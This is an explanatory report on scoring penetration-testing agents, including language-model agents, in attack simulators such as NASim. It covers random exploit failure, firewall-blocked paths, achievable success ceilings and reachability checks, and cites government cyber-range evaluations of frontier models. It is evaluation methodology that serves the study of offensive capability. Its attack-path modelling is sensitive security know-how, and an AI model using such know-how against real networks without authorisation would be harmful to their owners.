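# Random exploit failure and blocked paths in simulated cyberattacks: how they distort the measured success of attack agents

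## How a simulated attack is run and scored

Penetration testing means attacking a computer network with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses before a hostile party does. The work is slow and skilled testers are scarce, so researchers have tried for many years to automate it. Recent attempts use software agents that choose their own actions. Some learn by trial and error (reinforcement learning), and others use a large language model to choose each action. An agent can practise safely in an attack simulator, a program that holds a description of an imaginary network in memory and calculates the result of each action.

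To score an agent, an evaluator lets it attack many times and counts how often it reaches the goal. Each attempt is a *run*, which ends when the agent succeeds, gives up or runs out of steps. The *raw success rate* is the number of successful runs divided by the number of runs started. A run can fail even when the agent chooses its actions well, because exploits in simulators fail at random and firewalls put some goals out of reach.

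### The network and the attacker

The Network Attack Simulator (NASim) is a good example because much other work builds on it. *NASimJax* (Simon, Carrasquel and colleagues, 2026) calls it the most widely adopted simulator of its kind. *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning* (Schwartz, 2018) describes the first version, which came from an honours thesis at the University of Queensland.

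A NASim network consists of machines, called hosts, grouped into subnets. Each host has an operating system, some services (programs that listen for network traffic, such as a web server) and some processes (programs that run locally). Hosts in different subnets can communicate only if the subnets are connected and the firewall on that connection allows the traffic. Each firewall has a list of permitted services for each direction, and an empty list blocks everything. A host can also block specific services from specific other hosts.

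The attacker can scan, exploit or escalate privileges. Scans reveal which hosts a subnet contains or which services a host runs. An exploit uses a flaw in a service to gain access to a host, often with only an ordinary user's limited rights. Privilege escalation turns limited access into full control. Every action has a cost, which can represent time, money or noise. In the example network in NASim's *Understanding Scenarios*, one exploit costs 1 and works 90% of the time, while another costs 3 and always works. The goal is to gain full control of certain sensitive hosts within the step limit, which is the maximum number of actions allowed.

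NASim's *Creating Custom Scenarios* describes the smallest standard network, "tiny", which has three subnets with one host each. Only host 1 faces the internet, and the agent must gain full control of hosts 2 and 3 within 1,000 actions. The firewall forbids all traffic from host 1 to host 2, which makes that route a *blocked path*, a route on which every attack fails, however often the agent repeats it. A blocked path makes the goal unreachable only if there is no other route, and here the firewall lets the agent go from host 1 to host 3 and from there to host 2.

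### What happens in a run

At the start of a run, the agent controls nothing but knows the address of every host. NASim's *Sim-to-Real Gap Considerations* acknowledges that this is a simplification. The agent picks an action, the simulator updates the network and returns the result, and the cycle repeats. If the agent reaches the step limit before its goal, NASim counts the run as a failure.

The agent cannot see the firewall rules and has to infer them from which exploits work and which fail. Schwartz left the rules out, reasoning that a real attacker would need privileged access to read them. Current versions of the simulator also return error flags, which give a reason for a failed action. Schwartz's simulator marks a host as reachable once the attacker holds a machine in a connected subnet, even if the firewall between them blocks the traffic. A host can therefore appear open to attack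 when no exploit against it can work.

Each exploit carries a success probability, and the exact meaning of that number matters for everything that follows. NASim's *Actions*, the reference page for this part of the code, defines it as the chance that the action works *given that its preconditions hold*. For an exploit, the preconditions are that the attacker has discovered the host and can reach it, and that the host runs the right service on the right operating system. For privilege escalation, the attacker must already have access to the host, and the host must run the vulnerable process. Write p for the success probability. Then, for a single attempt:

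- P(success) = p, if every precondition holds
- P(success) = 0, if any precondition fails

An exploit against a host that the attacker cannot communicate with always fails, even if its p is 0.99.

A value of 0.8 in the network file means that an exploit has an 80% chance of succeeding when its preconditions hold, so the success rate across all attempts can be lower. Suppose an agent tries the exploit once on each of ten suitable hosts, five of them behind a firewall that blocks the service. On average, four attempts will succeed and six will fail. Five of those failures are certain because of the firewall, and the other is a *chance failure*, in which the preconditions held but the random draw failed. Trying again may well work after a chance failure, but a blocked attempt will always fail unless the agent finds another route.

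Other simulators also combine random failure with firewalls, as NASim does. *CyberBattleSim*, a research simulator from Microsoft, stores firewall rules with each machine, according to the overview in *The MAL Simulator* (2026). The sample settings in *Scenario Generation*, the guide to a related simulator called C-CyberBattleSim, draw exploit success rates at random between 0.6 and 1 and firewall-rule probabilities between 0 and 0.33.

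### Simulators and ranges

A simulator like NASim decides whether an exploit succeeds by checking its preconditions, looking up its success probability p and drawing a random number, without running the exploit. The alternative is a cyber range, a network of real or virtual machines with real operating systems and services that execute the agent's commands. Whether an attack works there depends on the machines rather than on a preset probability.

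Researchers still use simulators because agents that learn by trial and error need enormous numbers of attempts, and simulators run them quickly. Schwartz measured between about 17,000 and 126,000 simulated actions per second on a laptop, depending on the size of the network. Between two virtual machines, he timed the actions with a stopwatch, and a simple scan took a quarter of a second and an exploit took three to five seconds.

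Janisch, Pevný and Lisý (2023) combined the two approaches in *NASimEmu*. They trained an agent in a modified NASim and then ran it on a small network of virtual machines, where it gained access to a sensitive host and recovered the data within 17 steps. They noticed that connections on the virtual network were sometimes unreliable and that exploits sometimes failed for no obvious reason. This was a single demonstration and did not measure a failure rate, but it shows that seemingly random failures also occur outside simulators.

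The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, calls its exercise "The Last Ones" a simulation of an attack on a corporate network. This report calls it a range because the software actually runs, although the company is fictional. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes an agent using standard attack tools on many hosts in a virtualised environment.

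### Two networks and one score

An agent might have to exploit a web server (success probability 0.8), use that machine to exploit a database server (0.7), and then gain full control of the database server (0.9). These values are ordinary, and the same three appear in a sample NASim network that Kampakis, Rovai and colleagues (2026) generated with a language model in *Proving the Utility of Large Language Models in Cybersecurity Simulations*.

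Two versions of the network differ only in whether the firewall permits traffic from the web server to the database server. Network A permits it and network B blocks it, and there is no other route. The agent gets one try per step, and the random draws are independent.

In A, an agent that makes every move correctly succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504. In B, the second step has probability 0, so the whole product is 0. If half the test networks are of each kind, the agent's expected raw success rate is

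0.5 × 0.504 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.252,

or about 25%. This is a perfect planner. It has made no mistakes at all, and it fails three runs in four.

It helps to see where the runs go. Out of 1,000 runs, 500 on each network, the expected counts are:

| Outcome | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Fails at the web server | 100 | 100 |
| Fails at the database server | 120 | 400 |
| Fails to gain full control | 28 | 0 |
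| Reaches the goal | 252 | 0 |

The one-try rule simplifies the arithmetic. NASim itself lets an agent repeat a failed exploit until the step limit, which raises the figure for A but does not change the figure for B.

An evaluator who sees only a score of 25% learns very little about the agent, because different causes can produce the same score. Suppose instead that every test network is of type A, and that the agent chooses the right sequence of steps half the time and otherwise fails. Its expected success rate is 0.5 × 0.504, which is again 0.252. This agent could double its score by planning better, whereas the first has no room to improve. A third agent could be perfect and face no firewalls, but still score 25% because its exploits are weaker and each of its three steps succeeds with probability 0.63.

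A set of simulated networks can realistically include some that an agent can complete and some that it cannot. Janisch and colleagues state that their generator does not guarantee solvable networks, and they defend this as true to life. Simon and colleagues' generator instead repairs each random network so that an agent can complete it. They do this partly to make solve rates comparable across networks of different sizes and densities.

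### Who relies on the rate

Researchers use raw success rates mainly to compare agents. Schwartz reported a "solved proportion" over 30 runs as early as 2018. *APT-Agent* (2026) reports that its own agent succeeded in 59 of 70 runs (84%), compared with 49% and 19% for two other agents. Kampakis and colleagues rank three agents by their success rates over thousands of runs.

If all the agents face the same networks, closed networks distort the agents' ranking less than their success rates, because every agent loses the same share of runs. But closed networks also narrow the gaps between agents. On network A alone, the perfect planner and the agent that plans correctly half the time would score 50.4% and 25.2%. On the half-and-half mixture they score 25.2% and 12.6%, so the gap shrinks from about 25 percentage points to about 13. If two agents face different mixtures, even their order can be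 wrong.

A simple network can also inflate an agent's success rate. On one of Schwartz's three test networks, an agent that picked its actions at random solved 97% of the runs, while one of his trained agents solved 90%. Schwartz attributed the random agent's score to the simplicity of that network. With 500 steps per run, random actions were usually enough to solve it. The trained agent did better on reward, which subtracts a penalty for every action. The random agent's best run ended at −49, against +16 for the trained agent.

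Institutes that assess AI models have a harder task, because they want to know what a model can do, not just whether it beats another. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the Anthropic model had completed the range The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had completed it. The three successes prove that the range could be completed, but not what stopped the other seven attempts.

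AISI planted no route through its later range, Zero Energy. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Because the other two models found a way through, the older model's failures count against it. Had all three failed, it would have been unclear whether the range could be solved. AISI itself did not fully know what its network allowed. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected services that they should have reached only after taking over other machines.

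## What a random exploit failure represents

Whether an agent's failure on a simulator's random draw counts as bad luck depends on what a success probability such as 0.8 stands for. Researchers have used such numbers to mean quite different things.

### Where the numbers come from

Core Security, a company that sells penetration-testing software, estimated an exploit's probability of success by running it against a series of targets with a wide range of operating systems and application versions. Sarraute, Richarte and Lucángeli Obes (2013), in *An Algorithm to Find Optimal Attack Paths in Nondeterministic Scenarios*, used these probabilities in an attack planner they had first presented in 2011. The company could do this kind of testing in its lab, where more than 748 virtual machines ran every exploit in one of its products each night. Those nightly runs also supplied the exploits' average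 running times.

The planner decided which exploit to try first. Sarraute and colleagues proved that the expected time is shortest when exploits are tried in increasing order of time divided by probability of success. Suppose exploit A takes 10 seconds and works half the time, while exploit B takes 20 seconds and works 80% of the time. The ratio is 20 for A and 25 for B, so A goes first. The expected time is then 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20 seconds, compared with 20 + 0.2 × 10 = 22 seconds if B goes first. In either order, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9, assuming that their outcomes are independent. The planner never retries an exploit, so its model doesn't need to specify what would happen on a second try.

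Testing an exploit once on each of many machines doesn't show whether its failures are random or determined by the machine. If it works on 80 of 100 machines, it may have an 80% chance of working on any of them, or it may always work on those 80 and never on the other 20. Sarraute and colleagues treat each success probability as conditional on the environment. One of their example exploits is more reliable on Solaris than on versions of Windows with stronger memory protection. Conditioning on the environment means that each probability covers a less varied group of machines, but it doesn't show whether the remaining variation is random or due to differences within that group.

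Few researchers have a lab like that, and many take their numbers from public ratings instead. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is a standard for rating software flaws, and one of its older scales grades the complexity of an attack as low, medium or high. *Towards Automated Network Mitigation Analysis (extended)* (Speicher, Steinmetz and colleagues, 2017) converted the three grades into success probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 to study how defenders should spend a limited budget. Schwartz took the values from an earlier version of that work, which he cites under the name of Michael Backes, another of its authors. By default, his simulator samples exploit probabilities according to the complexity grades of the ten most common exploits of 2017.

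The conversion appears to be reversed. Both texts assign 0.2 to low complexity and 0.8 to high complexity, but low complexity in CVSS means that an attack needs few special conditions. If a network generator uses these values as printed, the easiest exploits fail 80% of the time and the hardest ones succeed 80% of the time.

Reversing the order would leave a deeper problem, because the CVSS grade measures several things at once. Schwartz describes the grade as reflecting how hard it is to find an exploitable machine, how likely the exploit is to succeed and how much skill it takes. His simulator already checks whether a host runs the matching service, so a random draw based on the grade counts part of the difficulty twice. The draw also builds some human skill into the network, when an evaluator is trying to measure the agent's skill.

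The same probabilities also had a different effect when used in a simulator. Speicher and colleagues calculate the chance that the single most promising sequence of steps succeeds, and they count the attack as failed if any step fails, so an exploit with a 0.2 chance of success keeps that chance. In Schwartz's simulator, the agent can repeat the exploit, and the chance of at least one success in ten tries is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89.

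Other values are based on judgement or convention. *Agent-based (BDI) modeling for automation of penetration testing* (2019) used 0.5 and 0.3 for two types of attack, based on its first author's experience as a tester. *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (2025) set every exploit to 0.9, following the original NASim benchmark.

### One draw per attempt, or one per network

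Suppose an exploit has p = 0.8 and the agent may try it five times on the same machine. The simulator could make a *fresh draw* for each attempt. All five tries then fail with probability 0.2⁵ = 0.00032, so the chance of getting in is

1 − (1 − p)⁵ = 1 − 0.00032 ≈ 0.9997.

Alternatively, the simulator could make a *fixed draw* once, when it creates the network. The exploit then either always works on this machine or never does. The 0.8 is the evaluator's uncertainty about which kind of machine it is, and the chance of getting in is 0.8 however often the agent tries. Out of 10,000 such machines, about 3 would remain uncompromised after five tries under fresh draws, compared with about 2,000 under fixed draws.

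The gap is even wider for less reliable exploits:

| Tries allowed | p = 0.8, fresh draws | p = 0.8, fixed draw | p = 0.3, fresh draws | p = 0.3, fixed draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.9997 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 10 | above 0.9999 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.30 |

Speicher and colleagues say that a random outcome can represent either an attack that is probabilistic by nature or an attacker's incomplete knowledge of the network. These two interpretations are easy to confuse because they are equivalent on the first attempt.

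NASim makes a new random draw each time the agent tries an exploit, and its success probability assumes that the exploit's preconditions are met. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) suggests that the probability could instead be the chance that some precondition holds. If someone copies a probability of this second kind into NASim, a fixed property of the machine becomes a random outcome that the agent can change by retrying.

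The simulator in *CyGym* (2025) keeps the two ideas apart. It first checks whether the device's configuration supports the exploit. If it doesn't, the exploit fails. If it does, the exploit succeeds with a separately specified probability. With c for the share of machines that the exploit fits and r for its reliability on those machines, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

c × [1 − (1 − r)ⁿ].

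Fresh draws are the case where c = 1, and a fixed draw is the case where r = 1. More tries bring the result closer to c but never above it.

### The key-and-lock argument

Becker, Reti and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Penetration Testing*, object to fresh draws altogether. They compared three learning algorithms, called A3C, Q-learning and DQN, in a version of NASim that they had modified so that every exploit probability is either 0 or 1. Their reasoning runs as follows:

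1. To set a probability in NASim, a designer has to estimate the chance that a service is exploitable.
2. Good estimates are hard to come by. Internet-wide scans can count services, but they favour the kinds that face the internet and don't show what share of them is vulnerable.
3. An agent trained on assumed probabilities would mostly just learn those probabilities.
4. In most cases, a real exploit fits a specific version of a specific service, as a key fits a lock. If the service is vulnerable the exploit works, and otherwise it doesn't.
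5. In NASim, an agent that keeps repeating an exploit eventually gets in, which contradicts step 4.

They conclude that chance should apply only when the network is created. In this approach, the fixed draw, a designer might randomly make 10 out of 100 file servers exploitable, and those same servers stay exploitable from then on.

Steps 1 to 3 give this conclusion little support. A designer who makes 10 servers in 100 exploitable still has to justify the 10, and the same data are missing. The argument depends on step 4, which Becker and colleagues say holds only "in most cases". Their own test scenarios show why that qualification is needed. Two of the vulnerable services can be exploited only if their settings are also right, so the version number alone doesn't determine whether an exploit works. An agent that finds the right version and uses the right exploit might seem to fail by chance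 when the cause is a setting it couldn't see.

Removing the random draws makes scores easier to interpret. Becker and colleagues tested 24 variants of each of three scenarios, all with a known perfect attack path. Agents trained with A3C on a single scenario solved all 24 variants in all three cases. Q-learning agents solved 24, 14 and 16. Exploits in this simulator cannot fail at random and every variant has a solution, so neither unlucky exploits nor unsolvable networks caused Q-learning's 10 and 8 failures.

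Real exploits are less dependable than keys. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that their agents trained without connection problems, crashes, timeouts or defences. They would leave technical faults to a separate program between the agent and the network. If that program retries after a dropped connection until the exploit works, the agent can treat the exploit as certain to work, but retrying won't help if the first attempt has crashed the target.

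An exploit can also fail because of timing. *MobileCybench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents look for vulnerabilities in mobile apps and the servers behind them, ran every configuration twice. Exploits against servers reproduced more reliably than exploits between apps on the same device, where timing and setup varied from run to run. But the agent had to build a new exploit each time, so part of this variation comes from the agent. It succeeded both times in 47 configurations, and in 42 of those the two exploits traced back to exactly the same software packages.

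To protect memory, many systems place a program's data at unpredictable addresses, which makes some exploits less reliable, as Sarraute and colleagues note. This case is awkward because the random placement generally stays the same until the program restarts. Two attempts a minute apart may therefore depend on the same placement, unless the program restarts between them.

So the reply refutes the claim that every probability should be 0 or 1, but it doesn't justify NASim's assumption that attempts on the same machine are independent and equally likely to succeed. A dropped connection fits that assumption reasonably well, but a memory layout that persists between attempts doesn't, and neither does a crash. Speicher and colleagues give an example with three outcomes: the exploit works with probability 0.5, does nothing with probability 0.49 and crashes the machine with probability 0.01. A simulator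 that models only success or failure treats the crash the same as the exploit doing nothing, even though retrying is pointless after a crash.

### Putting the uncertainty in the configuration

Another way to represent an attacker's uncertainty about whether an exploit will work is to make the exploit fully predictable but hide the machine's configuration. An earlier part of Sarraute's doctoral thesis, *Automated Attack Planning* (2013), gives exploits success probabilities. In a later part, based on work with Olivier Buffet and Jörg Hoffmann, he instead argues that the uncertainty belongs more naturally to the state of the network, because the configuration fully determines what an exploit does.

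Hoffmann (2015), in *Simulated Penetration Testing*, compared the main options. They differ in where they put the uncertainty:

| Type of model | Where the uncertainty sits | What happens if the attacker repeats a failed exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Classical planning | Nowhere; the planner treats the configuration as known | The question doesn't arise, because a planned exploit always works |
| Markov decision process (MDP) | In the outcome of each action | It succeeds eventually, unless a rule forbids repeats |
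| Partially observable MDP (POMDP) | In the hidden configuration | It fails again |

In the last row, the configuration doesn't change during the attack and fully determines the result of each action, as Hoffmann recommends assuming. NASim's exploits behave like those in the middle row, although NASim also hides some of the configuration from the agent.

To simplify the hidden-configuration model to an MDP, Hoffmann takes an exploit that needs a particular version of Windows and a particular service. He replaces those requirements with a success probability of 0.3, the chance that they hold on a machine with the same scan results. The MDP is much easier to solve, but its flaw is that an attacker who repeats the exploit often enough is certain to get in, even if the machine lacks the right configuration. Hoffmann compares this to throwing dice until the right outcome comes up.

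Hoffmann's remedy is to allow each exploit only once per target. An exploit with a 0.3 chance of success then behaves like a road that is closed with probability 0.7, and the attacker discovers the closure only by trying to drive down it. Hoffmann calls this the Canadian Hacker Problem, after a known problem about a traveller whose roads may be impassable. The change is important for scoring agents because, under the fixed draw, a failed exploit is a blocked path. It differs from a firewall only in that the evaluator drew the obstacle at random.

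The POMDP avoids the dice problem without a special rule, because the attacker learns from each result. Suppose a machine has one of ten equally likely configurations and exploit A works on three of them, so its chance of success is 0.3. A scan that rules out four of the other configurations raises that chance to 3 in 6, or 0.5. If the attacker tries A and it fails, that rules out the three configurations where A works, and the chance of success on a second try is 0. Suppose also that exploit B works on two of those three configurations and on no others. When A fails, B's chance of success also falls to 0. In an MDP with a fixed probability for B, it would still be 0.2.

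This accuracy makes the models harder to solve and set up. Hoffmann reports that he and his colleagues could not directly solve models with more than one host, and had to split networks into single-host problems. Someone also has to supply the starting probabilities for all the configurations, and he calls the question of where to get them wide open.

He also admits that the outcome of some exploits depends on what else the machine is running at the time, or on details too fine for any reasonable model to include. He considers such cases infrequent, but that would need to be measured.

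### Reliability on real machines

In one of the larger tests, *So long, and thanks for only using readily available scripts*, Holm and Sommestad (2017) examined whether modern tools are so convenient that an attacker only has to follow instructions and press buttons. They set up 204 vulnerable machines in a cyber range, used an automated vulnerability scanner to choose the exploits, and ran each exploit through a carefully planned procedure. Only 8 of 1,223 attempts succeeded, a rate of 0.65%, which is far below the success probabilities of 20% to 90% in simulator files.

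Using 0.0065 as an exploit's success probability in NASim would be a mistake. The experiment relied on a scanner to identify which machines met the preconditions, so its failures can include wrong matches, exploits that needed adjustment, and attempts that failed by chance. Holm and Sommestad emphasized skill, concluding that attacks on servers are still too complicated for novices who cannot tune them.

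All eight successes came from the same exploit module. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, the successes should have been spread across the modules roughly in proportion to how often each one ran. The clustering suggests that the choice of exploit mattered much more than chance. To calculate that module's reliability, the eight successes would have to be divided by the number of attempts made with that module alone.

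A second experiment supports the same conclusion. In *An Empirical Study of Automated Adversary Emulators*, Holm and Helgeson spent 1,700 hours testing four programs that imitate attackers in a cyber range. One of them, Lore, discovered every machine and compromised 97% of them on average. Another, Caldera, discovered 27% and compromised 7%, and a third, Infection Monkey, discovered 23% and compromised none. Lore's results show that nearly all the machines could be compromised, so impossible targets can't explain most of the other programs' failures. Bad luck also seems an unlikely explanation, since Caldera never found about three quarters of the machines. However, these results are for whole programs, so they reveal little about the reliability of any one exploit.

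An experimenter has to repeat an exploit on the same machine to learn whether its outcome varies between attempts or is fixed for that machine. *HAVE* (2026), which describes a system for checking whether a vulnerability is really exploitable, does this with virtual machines. A failed exploit can leave a program in an undefined state, so the system restores a saved copy of the machine before every trial. It then calculates the success rate with a confidence interval.

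Restoring the machine from a saved copy makes the trials comparable, but it also fixes the memory layout. If an exploit fails because of that layout, it will fail in every trial and its estimated reliability will be 0, although it might work after an ordinary restart. The trials therefore measure the exploit's reliability on one saved state of one machine. Its reliability across machines of that type could be quite different, and an experimenter would need many saved copies to estimate it.

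### When a failure is bad luck

If each attempt gets a new random draw, bad luck can explain a single failure, but it quickly becomes an unlikely explanation for a failed run as the agent retries. When an exploit succeeds with probability p = 0.8, five attempts in a row all fail only once in 3,125 times. If an agent gives up after the first failure with plenty of steps left, the run fails mostly because the agent stopped trying.

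Under a fixed draw, repeating a failed exploit is a mistake, and the agent should look for another exploit or another route. If there is none, no agent could have done better on that network, and rerunning the test on it will produce the same failure. Chance affects the result when the evaluator generates the network, so it averages out only over many networks.

Real failures are probably a mixture of bad luck and machines where the exploit can never work. Suppose the exploit can work on 900 of 1,000 machines, and each attempt on those 900 has an eight in nine chance of success. The first attempt succeeds on 800 machines, so an experimenter would report a success rate of 0.8. Of the 200 failures, 100 are bad luck and 100 are on machines where the exploit can never work. The agent tries again on all 200 and gets into about 89 more. Of the 111 or so machines that remain, only about 11 failed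 twice through bad luck. After one failure, the two causes are equally likely, but after two the odds are about nine to one that the exploit can never work on that machine.

In NASim, a failed exploit represents bad luck on that attempt, because the code makes a new random draw each time. An agent trained there learns to retry failed exploits, even if the designer took the probabilities from a source where they had a different meaning. On a network where the configuration decides the outcome, the same agent will waste steps on exploits that cannot work, and its score will fall because of a habit it learned in the simulator.

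## The best success rate a network allows, and when it is zero

An evaluator cannot learn anything about an agent's skill from its failure on a network that no agent could have completed. Evaluators therefore need to know the *achievable ceiling*, which is the best success rate any agent could have achieved on the same network under the same limits. A network is *impossible* if its ceiling is zero and *solvable* otherwise.

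### Defining the ceiling

A policy is a rule that prescribes an action for every situation in which the agent may find itself. Each policy has some probability of reaching the goal within the step limit, and the ceiling is the highest of these probabilities:

ceiling = max over all policies π of P(π reaches the goal within the step limit)

Planning researchers know this problem as MaxProb. Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet (2016), in *Goal Probability Analysis in MDP Probabilistic Planning*, compared algorithms for solving it, partly on simulated penetration tests. They calculate the probability by working backwards from the end of a run. A state in which the agent has reached the goal has the value 1, and a state in which it has no usable action left has the value 0. The value of any other state s is

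V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′),

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. For each action, the formula averages the values of the states that might follow, weighted by their probabilities. It then takes the best action. The ceiling is the value of the starting state. To include a step limit, the evaluator makes the number of remaining steps part of the state.

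A state can have the value 0 even though the agent can still act. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, call such a state a dead end. They distinguish problems in which a good policy avoids every dead end from problems in which some risk remains whatever the agent does. One minus the ceiling is the lowest chance of reaching a dead end that any policy can achieve.

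That distinction helps decide whether the agent caused a failure. The earlier exploit works with probability 0.5 on each attempt and crashes the target for good with probability 0.01. If the agent has no other exploit for that machine, its success probability is at most 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.01), or about 0.98, even with unlimited retries. The other 2% of runs end in a crash that no agent could have prevented. If the agent also had a safe exploit but chose the risky one, the same crash would be its mistake.

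### Why a ceiling can be zero

A network is *impossible by structure* if no sequence of the simulator's actions, however long, lets the agent reach the goal. Network B from the first section is an example, because the firewall blocks the only route to the database server.

A network is *impossible within the step limit* if a route exists but needs more actions than the limit allows. Network A needs three successful actions, so its ceiling is 0 with a limit of two attempts. Steinmetz and colleagues avoided this problem in their limited-budget tests by finding the smallest budget that gave any chance of success and setting budgets between 1 and 2 times that minimum.

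A network is *impossible with the given actions* if the simulator has a suitable action but the agent being tested does not. If an evaluator deletes the database exploit from one agent's list, network A becomes impossible for that agent but stays solvable for the other agents. Any difference between their success rates would then partly reflect their different action lists. StochNASim, the version of NASim in *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability*, has one exploit for every combination of operating system and service and one privilege escalation for every combination of operating system and process, so the agent never lacks an action that would fit a host.

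An evaluator can tell these cases apart by testing for them in order:

1. Check whether the goal is reachable with every action in the simulator and no step limit. If it isn't, the network is impossible by structure.
2. Repeat the check with only the agent's own actions. If the goal is now out of reach, the missing actions are the cause.
3. If the goal is reachable in both checks, compare the shortest successful sequence of actions with the step limit.

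These results apply only to the network as the simulator describes it. Hoffmann warns that finding no attack in a model does not show that the real network is safe. In AISI's range Zero Energy, for example, a misconfigured router opened a way to services that the designers had meant to protect.

### The reachability check

The first two tests use the same procedure:

1. List the hosts that the attacker holds at the start, with its level of access to each.
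2. Add every host, or higher level of access, that some permitted action could gain from what is already on the list.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round adds nothing.
4. See whether the list contains the goal.

On the two example networks, the check runs as follows:

| Round | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Attacker's own machine | Attacker's own machine |
| 1 | Adds the web server | Adds the web server |
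| 2 | Adds ordinary access to the database server | Adds nothing, so the check ends |
| 3 | Adds full control of the database server | |
| 4 | Adds nothing, so the check ends | |
| Result | Goal on the list: solvable, given enough steps | Goal not on the list: impossible |

The check also finds routes around blocked paths. In NASim's "tiny" network, where the path between hosts 1 and 2 is blocked, it adds host 1 in the first round, host 3 in the second and host 2 in the third.

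The list has to include levels of access as well as hosts. In StochNASim, an agent needs full control of a host before it can scan the host's subnet for new targets. An evaluator who tracked only hosts could approve a network where every agent gets stuck with ordinary access to the first host.

This procedure comes from research on attack graphs, diagrams of how an attacker could chain exploits together. *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis*, by Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik, describes a network as a set of statements that are either true or false, such as "the attacker has full control of host 3". Each exploit requires certain statements to be true and makes others true. Their program marks the statements in layers, starting with those that a single exploit can make true, and ignores any that no combination of exploits can make true.

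The check treats an exploit that works 1% of the time the same as one that always works, which is correct for deciding whether the ceiling is above zero. The chance that every necessary action works at the first attempt is the product of their probabilities, which is above zero if each probability is. Only an exploit with a probability of exactly 0 has to be left out, as in the version of NASim that Becker and colleagues modified.

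Lippmann, Ingols and colleagues (2005), in *Evaluating and Strengthening Enterprise Network Security Using Attack Graphs*, ignore probabilities for a different reason. Their tool, NetSPA, shows defenders how far an attacker could get into a network. It assumes the attacker will exploit any vulnerability within reach, because reliable details about individual exploits were hard to get and the tool was meant to analyse the worst case.

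Overestimating the attacker is the safer error for a defender, but an evaluator has more reason to worry about it. If each of network A's three exploits worked 1% of the time and the agent had three attempts in total, the best possible success rate would be one in a million. The network would still pass the check, and a reader might blame the agent for failing on it.

The check is fast because each round either adds at least one fact to the list or ends the check, so the number of facts limits the number of rounds. Ammann and colleagues show that the running time grows no faster than the number of exploits times the square of the number of facts. Without their approach, a program may have to examine combinations of facts, whose number doubles with every fact added.

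They compare their method with another group's program on a network of 5 hosts and 8 exploits. That program reportedly took two hours and produced a graph with 5,948 nodes and 68,364 connections. Their method would need at most 229 nodes, because the network had 229 facts. Lippmann and colleagues used related methods on real networks of up to 3,400 hosts and simulated networks of more than 40,000.

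**Finding the shortest attack.** An agent needs at least as many actions as the number of rounds it takes for the goal to appear. In network A, the goal appears in round 3, so an agent needs at least three actions. Hoffmann notes that when there is a single target and each exploit leads from one host to the next, finding the shortest attack is the same as finding the shortest path on a map.

With several targets, the round number can be lower than the number of actions the agent needs. For example, if an agent must take a gateway and then two hosts behind it, the check adds both hosts in round 2, but the agent needs three actions. Ammann and colleagues cite a proof that finding the shortest attack is NP-complete in general, so no known method is sure to stay fast as the number of exploits grows.

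### When a defender can take access back

The check never removes anything from its list, so it relies on the attacker never losing access. Ammann and colleagues call this assumption monotonicity. It holds in StochNASim, where no action takes access away from the agent.

Monotonicity is less restrictive than it may seem. Ammann and colleagues discuss an exploit that uses up a communication port on a machine between the attacker and the target. Strictly, the attacker can no longer use the port for anything else, but a clever attacker can often switch between the two uses, so treating the port as still available does little harm. Their laboratory spent more than a year describing exploits from training courses for penetration testers, and all of those exploits fitted the assumption at least as well as this one.

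However, they and Hoffmann both leave out the possibility that someone catches the attacker. If a defender can evict the attacker, the check may pass a network where the goal is impossible. Suppose an agent must hold the web server and the database server at the same time, but the defender always locks it out of the web server as soon as the database server falls. The check puts both servers on its list and reports success, even though no agent can hold both at the same time.

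To calculate the best success rate correctly, a program has to track which hosts the attacker holds at each moment, instead of every host it could ever hold. With 20 hosts, each either held or not, there are more than a million combinations.

A negative result is more robust. If an attacker who never loses access can't reach the goal, a defender who only removes access won't make it reachable. But a defender who also moves services or rewrites firewall rules might accidentally open a route, which could make the negative result wrong.

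Some evictions are random, so the attacker might escape them. The network then remains solvable, but the best success rate it allows is lower. The check cannot measure this drop because its result is only yes or no.

### Calculating the ceiling for network A

Network A has one route and one exploit for each step, so the best policy is simply to repeat the current step until it works. Let i be the step that the agent has to complete next, p_i the success probability of that step, and t the number of attempts left. The chance of reaching the goal is

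V(i, t) = p_i × V(i+1, t−1) + (1 − p_i) × V(i, t−1).

The first term covers a successful attempt, after which the agent moves to the next step. The second covers a failed attempt, after which it retries the same step. In both cases it has one fewer attempt left. V is 1 once all the steps are complete and 0 if the attempts run out first. Sarraute and colleagues use the same product of probabilities for a chain of actions without retries. Both calculations assume that the outcomes are independent.

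With success probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, the formula gives these values:

| Attempts left | Only full control still to gain | Database server next | Web server next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.990 | 0.630 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.882 | 0.504 |
| 4 | 0.9999 | 0.964 | 0.806 |
| 5 | above 0.9999 | 0.989 | 0.932 |

The last column gives the ceiling on the success rate for a run that starts with that many attempts. With four attempts, it is 0.8 × 0.882 + 0.2 × 0.504 = 0.806. The zeros mark dead ends, where the agent can still act but can no longer succeed, such as when it has two attempts left and all three steps still to complete.

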